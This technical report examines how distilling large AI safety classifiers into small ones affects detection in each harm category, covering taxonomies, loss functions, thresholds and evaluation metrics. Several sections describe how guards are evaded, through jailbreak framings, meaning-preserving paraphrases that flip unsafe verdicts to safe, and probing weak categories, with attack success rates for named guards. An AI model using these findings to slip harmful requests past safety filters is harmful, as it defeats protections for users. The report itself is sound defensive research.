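# Robustness of distilled safety classifiers across harm categories

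## Guard models, harm categories and what robustness means

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether the text going into or coming out of a language model is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use guards as filters. Most well-known guards are themselves language models with billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes them slow and costly to run. Developers therefore also build small guards by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to copy the judgements of a large "teacher". A guard is robust if it keeps judging correctly when inputs are reworded, disguised or unfamiliar. This report examines whether the student keeps the teacher's robustness for every kind of harm or only on average.

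### What a guard takes in and returns

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for many later guards. It takes either the user's prompt alone or the prompt with the chatbot's reply (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024). In version 3, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, the software puts the text into a template that lists 14 hazard categories, coded S1 to S14. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories the text violates.

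Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a fake invoice to trick a company into paying. The guard should return "unsafe" and the code S2, which stands for nonviolent crimes. If the user asks how accountants spot fake invoices, the guard should return "safe" and no code.

Mozilla.ai's version returns a verdict without a score. Other guards produce a probability, either for the whole text or for each category, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging.

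### Harm taxonomies

A harm taxonomy lists and defines the harm categories that a guard works from. The closest to a common taxonomy is the one in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit industry association MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, are "contextual" because an operator might allow them in one product and forbid them in another.

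The definitions require different kinds of judgement. For most crimes, a reply may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. For child sexual exploitation, even describing the abuse is a violation. Defamation requires a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, while medical or legal advice violates the standard if it lacks a disclaimer. A guard can detect a missing disclaimer from the text alone, but it cannot check a claim about a real person that way. Fedorov and colleagues name defamation, intellectual property and elections as categories that may need current factual knowledge, and they recommend more complex systems where those harms matter most.

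Guards use different taxonomies. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists 14 open guards, including Google's ShieldGemma with 4 categories, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 10 and NVIDIA's Nemotron with 23. Even Llama Guard, whose codes follow MLCommons, has separate categories for elections and code interpreter abuse that AILuminate lacks. These differences make direct comparison meaningless in places. For example, passing a piece of dangerous medical advice is an error for a guard that has a category for medical advice, but consistent with the policy of a guard that doesn't.

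Researchers have ways around this, but all have drawbacks. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a new small guard, maps every guard's labels to safe or unsafe before comparing them, which discards the categories. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, kept the categories, but had to merge the overlapping ones into 15 and relabel all 32,460 samples from nine datasets. Three commercial language models agreed on both verdict and categories for 20,133 samples, and human annotators settled the other 12,327. Of the unsafe samples, 35.17% violated more than one category, so harms overlap even under a careful taxonomy.

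Mo and colleagues then ran Llama Guard 3 8B (8 billion parameters) on this set as Meta had released it. It correctly distinguished safe from unsafe 70.0% of the time but scored 3.86 out of 100 for naming the right categories. After fine-tuning (further training) on the new taxonomy, the category score rose to 68.80. Some of that gain must come from training on the same data sources as the test, but much of the original failure seems to have occurred because the guard was using the wrong list of categories.

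In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) were the strictest about comparing models across taxonomies. They grouped the 12 AILuminate hazards into seven categories but chose not to score ShieldGemma or IBM's Granite Guardian. They reasoned that any disagreement would reflect the mapping between taxonomies, not the models.

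### Counting errors

A guard can pass something harmful or flag something harmless, and the standard metrics count those two errors in different ways. Cruz Filho and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 8B, the teacher for their small guards, on 6,361 prompts:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 4,241 | 29 |
| Guard passes | 1,520 | 571 |
| Total | 5,761 | 600 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, here 73.6% (4,241 of 5,761). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 4.8% (29 of 600). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 99.3% (4,241 of 4,270). F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), about 0.85 here. It is closer to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot fully make up for poor recall.

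Precision depends heavily on the share of harmful prompts in the test set, and nine in ten of these prompts were harmful. On a service where one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a guard with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag about 74 harmful prompts and 479 harmless ones in every 10,000, giving a precision of about 13%.

The decision threshold is the probability above which a guard flags a text. Lowering it catches more harm but causes more false alarms. Cruz Filho and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 for every category because their tuning data contained no harmless prompts, so tuning would have lowered the thresholds with no penalty for false alarms.

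How a guard's labels are counted can have the same effect as changing its threshold. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe, the guard had 83.97% recall and 68.79% precision, and came first in their ranking of 14. When they counted it as safe, recall fell to 46.75% and precision rose to 89.12%, which would have put the guard tenth. Similarly, a student with lower recall than its teacher in one category may have lost the ability to recognise that harm, or it may only give that harm slightly lower probabilities, which a new threshold would correct.

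### Three kinds of robustness

Deliberate disguise gets the most attention. In a jailbreak, an attacker presents a harmful request as fiction, as academic research or in code, hoping that the guard will not recognise it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guards, and all of them did worse on prompts newly written for the study than on prompts from public collections. There were only 145 new prompts, and the guards may have been trained on some of the public ones, so the gap could reflect familiarity with old disguises, weakness against new ones, or both.

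A guard can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guards on chatbot replies that a language model had reworded, after filtering out rewordings that changed the meaning. In the paper's opening example, a guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to count as safe. The paper then measured how often at least one paraphrase flipped a guard's verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the replies a guard had confidently judged safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe, depending on the guard. Counting a reply when any one of its paraphrases flips the verdict inflates these rates, but the imbalance is worrying because harmless rewording mostly changed verdicts from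 unsafe to safe.

The last kind concerns new data sources. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states the assumption behind a deployed guard, which is that future inputs will resemble the ones used to calibrate it. To test what happens when they don't, Mo and colleagues fine-tuned guards on seven of their nine sources and tested them on the other two. For Llama Guard 3 8B, accuracy at telling safe from unsafe fell only from 88.20% to 84.77%, but F1 on unsafe content fell from 90.46 to 66.11, and the score for naming the right categories, averaged with equal weight for each category, fell from 68.80 to 28.93. Accuracy fell less because the held-out sources are mostly harmless, and correctly passing harmless text counts toward accuracy.

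A guard can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give the same score to every paraphrase of a reply, and the guards' verdicts flipped much less often on ordinary paraphrases. Results were mixed on styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For Llama Guard 3, the flip rate on these styles fell from 58% to 37% among replies confidently judged unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% among those confidently judged safe.

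### Attack categories and harm categories

An attack category describes how someone disguises a request, and a harm category describes what the request is for. The two are independent. A request for help with fraud can be made plainly, inside a role-play or as a supposed corporate security test, and so can a request for help with self-harm. A full test of a guard would therefore cover every combination of harm category and attack category.

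AILuminate partly tests robustness within each hazard. Each of its two prompt sets has 1,000 prompts per hazard, some from a "naive" user who asks outright and others from a "knowledgeable" user who adds a misleading context. Neither type of user represents an expert attacker. MLCommons runs a separate jailbreak benchmark.

Many studies report results only by attack type. Young's 21 categories, for example, mostly describe the form of an attack, such as research framing, corporate framing or a direct order to ignore instructions. Such results help someone defending against a particular trick, but they average over harms and can hide large differences between them. A guard that stops 80% of role-play attacks might stop nearly all of those about violence but fewer than half of those about fraud.

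### Why small guards, and which ones exist

A guard often has to finish before the user sees anything. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guards, argues that a guard can be accurate and still too slow to deploy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two guards that reason from a written policy supplied by the user, and acknowledges that they are hard to scale to all the content on a platform. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its own internal model of this type should assess. A small guard that misses a category at this first stage can prevent the harmful text from reaching the large model.

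On phones, memory is the tighter limit. Llama Guard 3 8B takes up 14.9 GB and the 1B version 2.8 GB. Fedorov and colleagues compressed the smaller model to about 440 MB and ran it on an Android phone, where it produced its first token (a word or piece of a word) within 2.5 seconds. Guard models are also built for ordinary processors without a graphics card. Cruz Filho and colleagues report that current guards take seconds per request on such processors, while one of their student models, with 66 million parameters, took about 24 milliseconds on a six-core desktop machine.

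The guards below appear repeatedly in comparisons published in 2025 and 2026. Older versions stay in use for a long time. *UniGuard* and *RealGuard* (2026), another paper proposing a new guard, both still use Llama Guard 3 8B as a baseline.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Meta | 1, 8, 12 | 14 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4, 8 | 10 |
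| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9, 27 | 4 |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2, 5, 8 | custom |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | 8 | 23 |
| WildGuard | Allen AI | 7 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20, 120 | custom |

Across families, a guard's size is a poor guide to its quality. Harsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between size and recall in 14 guards (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). But those guards also differ in training data and policy, so we can infer little from this result about what happens when a developer distils one guard into a smaller one.

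It also concerns overall recall, which can hide large differences between categories. In the same tests, WildGuard flagged 74% of harmful content overall, but 97% of violent content and 58% of threats. If a teacher flags 90% of harmful prompts in each of 12 equally common categories, a student that flags 95.5% in eleven of them and 30% in the twelfth has the same average. Its developer might well ship it as a faithful copy. But attackers choose categories deliberately. Someone who wants help with fraud asks about fraud, and someone who only wants to get past the guard can try one category after another until a request goes through. The question is therefore whether a student that matches its teacher on average also matches it in the category where the student is weakest.

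## How a large guard is distilled into a small one

To distil a guard, developers collect prompts, have the large guard (the teacher) label them, decide how much detail to keep from the labels, train the small guard (the student) and set its threshold. Any of these steps can weaken the student's performance on one harm category while barely changing its average across categories.

### Collecting the prompts

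The student learns to copy the teacher only on the prompts its developers collect. Cruz Filho and colleagues combined 24 public datasets into about 97,000 prompts. About two-thirds were safe, and self-harm, the rarest of their seven harm categories, had only about 1,300 prompts. Because public data on child sexual abuse and on weapons was scarce, they merged each into a broader category, so their students cannot classify either one separately. Licence terms also kept about 22,000 of the prompts out of the version meant for commercial use.

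Developers can widen coverage by having a language model write synthetic prompts. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, added 100,000 of them to a public training set. They included each prompt with a refusal, with a harmful reply and on its own, so that the student would learn to judge both prompts alone and whole exchanges. When they grouped the prompts by similarity, the original data formed 65 clusters and the enlarged data formed 332.

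That is a large gain in variety, but the clusters may be spread unevenly across harm categories. A language model could produce hundreds of new requests about violence and almost none about defamation. A developer who wants to strengthen a weak category has to generate prompts for that category and count them. Cruz Filho and colleagues propose this for their own sparse categories. They advise against translating prompts into another language and back, a common way of producing variants, because it tends to remove the harmful intent.

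### Labelling them with the teacher

Cruz Filho and colleagues compared candidate teachers before choosing Llama Guard 3 8B. The 1B version largely failed to apply the self-harm and sensitive-information labels. A student trained on its labels would have had few examples marked as self-harm, however many self-harm prompts the developers collected.

The 8B teacher also made labelling mistakes. It often omitted the sensitive-information category on a set of 1,711 synthetic prompts containing personal data, so the developers added that label themselves. It also labelled as safe some prompts from two collections that contained only harmful requests. The developers relabelled about 150 of these using a second guard and the datasets' own labels, and dropped another 90. They could catch these errors only because they knew that every prompt in those collections was harmful. In a dataset that mixed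 safe and harmful prompts, such errors would probably go unnoticed, and the student would train on harmful prompts labelled as safe.

Distillation can raise an image classifier's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared students trained by distillation with identical students trained only on the true labels. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, distillation raised one student's average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. On a smaller dataset with many rare classes, the teacher was often confidently wrong on the classes that lost accuracy, and the student copied much of this misplaced confidence. Rarity alone did not explain the losses, because distillation improved even the worst class on an easier ten-class dataset with equally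 uneven class sizes.

A teacher can also omit a category by labelling only one harm per prompt. In the commercial part of the data that Cruz Filho and colleagues used, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels carried two categories. Mo and colleagues labelled other data more carefully and found more than one category in over a third of unsafe samples. The datasets differ, but the gap is so wide that the teacher probably left out many second harms. If a prompt involves both fraud and a privacy violation and the teacher labels only the fraud, the student learns that the prompt does not violate privacy.

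### Soft and hard labels

A soft label is the teacher's probabilities, and a hard label is the verdict after applying a threshold to them. If a teacher gives one prompt a 0.55 probability of being unsafe and another 0.99, both get the hard label "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.5, so a student trained on hard labels gets no information about how close the first prompt was to the threshold.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed that soft labels help a small network classify handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when they trained it only on the true labels, and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's soft labels. They attribute this to the probabilities the large network gives to wrong answers, which show how it generalises. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million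 chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The smaller network can learn from these probabilities which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

Probabilities that small have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by raising the "temperature". A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

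p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a guard has to assign a request for a fake invoice to one of three categories, and its logits are 6 for nonviolent crimes, 3 for privacy and 0 for self-harm.

| Label | Nonviolent crimes | Privacy | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, T = 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Soft, T = 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

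At the higher temperature, the label clearly shows that the request is closer to a privacy violation than to self-harm. The developers use the same temperature for the teacher and the student during training, then set the student back to T = 1.

A guard that only distinguishes safe from unsafe passes much less information to the small model. Its soft label amounts to one number, which indicates confidence but not the kind of harm. A fraud prompt and a self-harm prompt that both score 0.7 get identical labels.

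Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) argue in *Subclass Distillation* that distillation is least efficient with two classes. The information in a hard label grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, but the information a soft label can carry about how the teacher generalises grows in direct proportion to that number. To test this, they sorted ten classes of photographs into two groups of five and measured how often small networks assigned a picture to the right group. A network trained only on the group labels scored 89.1%, and ordinary distillation raised this to 90.1%. A network trained on the ten original classes scored 91.3% on the same task. If guards behave similarly, teaching a student the harm categories could also improve its safe-or-unsafe verdict.

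Müller and colleagues closed that gap without the original labels by training the teacher to divide each group into subclasses of its own. *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (2024) describes a way to extract such subclasses from an existing teacher without retraining it, which would take a lot of compute for a guard with billions of parameters.

Soft labels do not always help. Lee and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3 into a safe-or-unsafe student at several temperatures, and hard labels worked best. They did not test why. One plausible reason is that soft labels carry little extra information when there are only two classes. Another is that the teacher's probabilities are unreliable, and a student trained on soft labels learns to copy their errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the gap between guards' confidence and how often they were right.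 Averaged over seven test sets, it was about 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 8B and 25.8 for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 2B.

### Computing the loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce by adjusting the student's parameters. Lee and colleagues use a standard form:

Loss = (1 − λ) · KL(teacher ‖ student) + λ · cross-entropy with the true label

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. It equals Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i), which is zero when the two agree. Cross-entropy is −ln of the probability that the student gives to the true label. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the true label counts. Developers who raise the temperature T also multiply the KL term by T², because its influence on the student's parameters otherwise shrinks by roughly that factor.

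For example, the teacher gives a harmful prompt about fraud a 0.8 probability of being unsafe, the student gives it 0.6, and λ is 0.5.

- KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.092
- Cross-entropy = −ln(0.6) = 0.511
- Loss = 0.5 · 0.092 + 0.5 · 0.511 = 0.301

At T = 1, the loss on this prompt is lowest when the student's probability equals a weighted average of the two labels, here 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.9. Training therefore raises the student's probability from 0.6 towards 0.9.

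The same average determines what the student learns when the teacher misses a harm. If the teacher had given this prompt only 0.2, the student's target would be 0.6, which is still above a threshold of 0.5, so the student would learn to flag the prompt. With λ = 0.3, the target would be 0.44 and the student would learn to pass it. A weight of 0.3 is realistic. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) uses it to train small models that grade eye disease, and Hinton and colleagues also got their best results with a low weight on the true labels. A low weight makes sense if the teacher is nearly always right, but it is risky in a category where the teacher is weak. Lukasik and colleagues suggest a separate mixing weight for each class, so that the student relies less on the teacher where it is unreliable.

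This remedy requires true labels from a source other than the teacher, and the training data for distilled guards often lacks them. In *HarmAug*, Lee and colleagues used the teacher's own verdicts as the "true" labels for the synthetic prompts. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained only on the teacher's hard labels, apart from the corrections described above. Changing λ could not have corrected the teacher's missed harms in either case.

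The order of the two models in the KL term also matters. Suppose the teacher gives a prompt 70% for nonviolent crimes and 30% for privacy, and the student gives it 100% for nonviolent crimes. KL(teacher ‖ student) is then infinite, but KL(student ‖ teacher) is only 0.36. A small student that cannot match the teacher exactly could therefore drop the less likely category with little penalty under KL(student ‖ teacher). KL(teacher ‖ student), by contrast, spreads the student's probabilities too widely, so *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which distils a guard from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters, combines the two forms.

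For guards that write their verdict as text, developers can apply the KL term to each token. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages it over all positions in the output. In a Llama Guard verdict, only the number in the code identifies the category, so averaging over all the tokens gives the category a small share of the loss. Even so, Fedorov and colleagues report that distillation helped their small guard learn how the teacher divides its probability among unsafe categories.

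### Averages and category weights

Training normally minimises the average loss over all prompts, so a category counts in proportion to how many prompts it has. Self-harm made up about 1.3% of the prompts that Cruz Filho and colleagues collected. A student that never flagged self-harm would still label almost 99% of those prompts correctly for that category.

*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022) compares this standard objective with two others. The balanced objective averages the losses of the classes, giving each class equal weight however many examples it has. The robust objective is the highest loss of any class. If a common class has 90% of the examples and a loss of 0.1, and a rare one has 10% and a loss of 1.0, the standard objective is 0.19, the balanced one 0.55 and the robust one 1.0. The standard objective can therefore be low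 while the student is still failing on the rare class.

To improve the student's performance on its worst class, Wang and colleagues repeatedly measure its loss on held-out examples and raise the weight of the classes with the highest loss. The labels on those examples can come from the teacher or from people. Teacher labels are cheaper, but a student that copies the teacher's mistakes would score well in the classes where both are wrong.

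Cruz Filho and colleagues use fixed weights instead. Their non-generative neural students have a separate output for each category, and the loss on prompts that belong to a category is multiplied by:

weight = √(negatives / positives), capped at 12

Positives are the training prompts labelled with the category, and negatives are all the others. The table applies the formula to 97,000 prompts. The self-harm count is real but approximate, and the other two are invented for comparison.

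| Category | Positives | Negatives / positives | Square root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 73.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Very rare | 300 | 322.3 | 18.0 | 12 |

Without the square root, each self-harm prompt would count about 74 times, so a few mislabelled ones could seriously distort training. The square root leaves the common category's positives outweighing self-harm's by about 2.6 to 1 instead of 7.7 to 1. The cap keeps the rarest category from dominating training. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that this weighting was the only decisive part of their method.

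Weighting also makes the student flag prompts more readily. If the real probability that a prompt belongs to a category is p and the weight is w, the loss is lowest when the student's output is wp / (wp + 1 − p). That output reaches 0.5 when p is 1 / (1 + w), which is about 10% for self-harm. Some of the recall gained by weighting may therefore be what a lower threshold would have given, along with extra false alarms. Weighting can't recover harmful prompts that the teacher labelled safe, because they count as negatives and the student still learns to pass them.

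### Setting the threshold

Suppose a student gives self-harm prompts probabilities between 0.3 and 0.45 and harmless prompts less than 0.1. Its recall on self-harm would be zero with a threshold of 0.5 for every category, but lowering the self-harm threshold to 0.2 would catch every self-harm prompt without flagging any harmless ones.

Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used to train a student digit classifier, which then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. When they added a constant 3.5 to the student's logit for 3 and changed nothing else, it misclassified only 14. The student had learned a good deal about threes from the soft labels on other digits, but its scores for 3 were consistently too low. They chose the constant using the test set, which makes the result look better than it should, and digits are much easier to classify than harmful requests.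 A safe-or-unsafe guard would also get no such information about a missing category, because its soft labels do not include categories.

Thresholds set separately for each category can vary widely. In one version of *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle text and images, they range from 10% to 99% for text replies. To set each threshold well, developers need harmful examples from that category and harmless examples that resemble them. Rare categories have the fewest of both, so their thresholds are the least certain.

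### Pruning and quantization

Developers often combine distillation with two other ways of shrinking a model, neither of which requires a teacher. Pruning removes parts of a network, such as whole layers. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a small set of values.

Fedorov and colleagues combined pruning, quantization and distillation to make the phone-sized Llama Guard. They pruned the underlying model from 16 layers to 12 and made the layers narrower, which left 1.1 billion parameters. Quantization then reduced it from 2.1 GB to about 0.5 GB. They also removed the connections to all but 20 of its roughly 128,000 output tokens, since a guard needs little more than "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. They used distillation from a larger Llama Guard to recover quality lost in the compression. When such a guard does worse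 than its teacher in some category, the cause may be pruning or quantization rather than distillation.

Quantization can change a student's verdicts even when its training is the same. When Cruz Filho and colleagues quantized their 0.5-billion-parameter student to 8 bits, its F1, averaged equally over the seven categories, fell from 0.503 to 0.467. They think rounding moved borderline probabilities across the fixed threshold. If so, the categories with the most borderline cases would be affected most. They also used a 4-bit quantized teacher to label the training prompts.

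## How worst-category performance is measured

To check whether a student detects one kind of harm less well than its teacher, an evaluator compares the two models' recall in each harm category. Most studies then reduce the category results to one number, such as the lowest recall. That number reflects the student's ability, but it also depends on how many harmless texts the student flags, how many test items each category has and how accurate their labels are.

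### Recall with and without an attack

For a harm category c:

recall_c = harmful items in c that the guard flags / all harmful items in c

To measure robustness, the evaluator disguises the same items and computes recall again. Many studies instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of the items caught in plain form that the guard misses once they are disguised. The share it catches in both forms is plain recall × (1 − attack success rate). Suppose a guard catches 90% of plain fraud requests and misses 20% of those when they are disguised, while for privacy the figures are 50% and 10%. Privacy would look more robust by attack success rate alone, but the guard catches only 45% of privacy requests in both forms, compared with 72% of fraud requests.

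Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on *GUARDSET-X*, a benchmark also called Poly-Guard, and then attacked the five strongest. They used only items that all five had caught in plain form, which gives every guard the same starting point but excludes any item that even one of them missed. The average attack success rate ranged from 19.8% against WildGuard to 92.8% against the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. For WildGuard, the rate varied from 3.6% in finance to 35.6% on content that violates the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

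Some tests disguise each item in several ways and count it as caught only if the guard flags every version. The score falls as versions are added. If a guard has an independent 90% chance of catching each version, it catches all five versions of an item only 59% of the time. Two such scores are comparable only if the tests used the same number of versions.

### Turning category results into one number

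Five summaries are common:

- Micro average: all harmful items flagged, divided by all harmful items, regardless of category.
- Macro average: the mean of the category recalls, so that each category counts equally.
- Worst-category recall: the lowest recall of any category.
- Best-to-worst gap: the highest category recall minus the lowest.
- Normalised standard deviation: the standard deviation of the category recalls divided by their mean.

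The table shows these measures for four of the 14 guards that Harsh and colleagues compared. Their comparison used 79,331 texts in eight categories, and 43,393 of the texts were harmful. GuardReasoner is a 3-billion-parameter guard. EthicalEye and MetaHateBERT are much smaller classifiers built to detect toxic language and hate speech.

| Guard | Micro average | Macro average | Worst category | Gap (points) | Normalised standard deviation |
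|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0% | 85.4% | 72.6% (threats) | 25.4 | 0.11 |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 54.2% | 18.6% (violence) | 73.7 | 0.50 |
| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 57.7% | 18.9% (profanity) | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 12.9% | 3.6% (violence) | 25.4 | 0.67 |

The micro average gives little weight to small categories, such as suicide and self-harm, which has 173 items here. The macro average weights all categories equally, which moves GuardReasoner ahead of EthicalEye, but high scores in some categories can still offset a low score in another.

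Worst-category recall prevents that, but it doesn't reflect performance in any other category or show which one failed. EthicalEye and GuardReasoner have almost the same worst-category recall because each misses about four-fifths of the content in one category. That category is violence for EthicalEye and profanity for GuardReasoner, which few operators would consider equally serious failures.

The gap between categories does not reflect overall performance. Qwen3Guard and MetaHateBERT have the same gap, although one catches most harmful content and the other almost none. Dividing the gap by the mean distinguishes them, but both measures still get worse when a guard improves only in its best category.

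### Comparing the student with the teacher

Dividing the student's recall by the teacher's in each category most directly measures what distillation preserved. Comparing only their averages or minimums can miss losses in individual categories. Kang and colleagues scored successive Llama Guard models on 23 categories drawn from Instagram's rules. From Llama Guard 3 8B to Llama Guard 4, the mean F1 rose from 0.575 to 0.605 and the lowest category score rose from 0.217 to 0.440. But F1 fell in ten categories, including violent threats, where it went from 0.679 to 0.554.

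The ratio of student recall to teacher recall does not show how often the teacher itself fails. If both models catch 30% of privacy violations, the ratio is 1.0. The ratio also understates losses where the teacher is very good. If the teacher's recall is 98% and the student's is 95%, the ratio is 0.97, but the student misses two and a half times as many harmful items. Both recalls should therefore appear next to the ratio.

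### Why recall needs a false-positive rate

A guard that flags everything has 100% recall in every category and no gap between categories. Heavy flagging can also raise worst-category recall in real comparisons, to a lesser degree. Harsh and colleagues included PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier that flags 59% of harmful texts and, its published scores imply, 54% of harmless ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. Yet its worst-category recall is 34%, against 24% for DuoGuard, a half-billion-parameter guard that flags only 24% of harmless texts.

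F1 only partly accounts for false alarms. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard that flags half the items at random scores about 0.50 in every category, and one that flags everything scores 0.67. In the Instagram results from Kang and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has a lowest F1 of 0.420, almost twice the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.217. But the smaller model's scores on Instagram and X imply that it flagged about 44% of harmful posts and 45% of harmless ones, so its results are even across categories because it is guessing in all of them. The paper also cites this model's higher average F1 as evidence that small guards can beat large ones, but these flagging rates undermine that evidence.

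Of the guards, the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had the highest worst-category F1 on Instagram, at 0.596. But it ranked only fifth by mean F1, and it flagged nearly half of the harmless posts on Instagram and X.

Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, is a simple correction. A guard that flags at random scores zero. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses J because, unlike precision, it does not directly depend on how common harmful items are.

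Ranking the 14 guards by J instead of recall changes the order considerably. Qwen3Guard drops from first to seventh because it flags about 46% of harmless texts. That rate would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmless if Perspective, an automated toxicity scorer, gave it 0.5 or less, and 79% of these texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

Measuring the false-positive rate for each category requires harmless texts on the same subject. A guard might flag any mention of suicide, including a question about how to support a grieving friend, and testing it on harmless recipes would not reveal this. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a compact guard, therefore pairs harmful topics with related harmless ones, such as drugs with pharmacology. Kang and colleagues had a language model make minimal edits to each harmful text, keeping the subject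 but making the purpose harmless.

### Fixed thresholds and matched false-positive rates

Testing each guard at its default threshold partly measures how cautious its developer was. To compare ability, an evaluator can set the thresholds so that every guard flags the same share of the same harmless texts, and then compare recall. Matching the guards this way can reverse the ranking found at their default thresholds.

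For example, in tests by Harsh and colleagues, counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe instead of unsafe reduced the guard's recall from 84% to 47% and its false-positive rate from 46% to 7%. Nemotron, at its only setting, caught 77% of harmful texts and flagged 31% of safe ones. To match Nemotron's false-positive rate, an operator could count a random 62% of the texts Qwen3Guard labels controversial as unsafe and the rest as safe. Qwen3Guard would then catch about 70% of harmful texts, fewer than Nemotron. The difference might be smaller if Qwen3Guard gave a finer score than its three labels.

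Guards that answer in words can often supply a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a guard for a local language context, uses the probability of the first token in its answer. Kang and colleagues did not use scores because many commercial guards do not expose them, and because they saw no clear evidence that token probabilities are calibrated, meaning that texts scored 0.7 are harmful 70% of the time. The lack of exposed scores is a real obstacle, but calibration matters less here because matching requires only that harmful texts tend to score higher than harmless ones.

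The ranking of classifiers can also depend on the false-positive rate at which the evaluator compares them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of a guard, D and H, with the original at several such rates, measured on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives recall on 105 test requests.

| False-positive rate | Original | D | H |
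|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 47% | 60% |
| 1% | 24% | 89% | 88% |
| 2% | 45% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% | 97% |

H is better at the strictest setting and D is better at 2%. The original looks useless at 0.1% but catches two-thirds of the requests at 10%. If the original were a student model, whether its developer called the distillation a failure would depend largely on the choice of rate.

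Guards with the same false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless text can have different rates on another. With all three versions set to a 1% false-alarm rate on WildChat, D flagged 9.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words in innocent contexts, while H flagged 4.8% and the original 0.4%. The choice of harmless text also affected the results in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which compared Llama Guard 3 with language models' own refusals at equal false-alarm rates. The guard's median advantage was about 7 percentage points with the threshold set on all the harmless prompts, but about 3 points with it set on one group of them.

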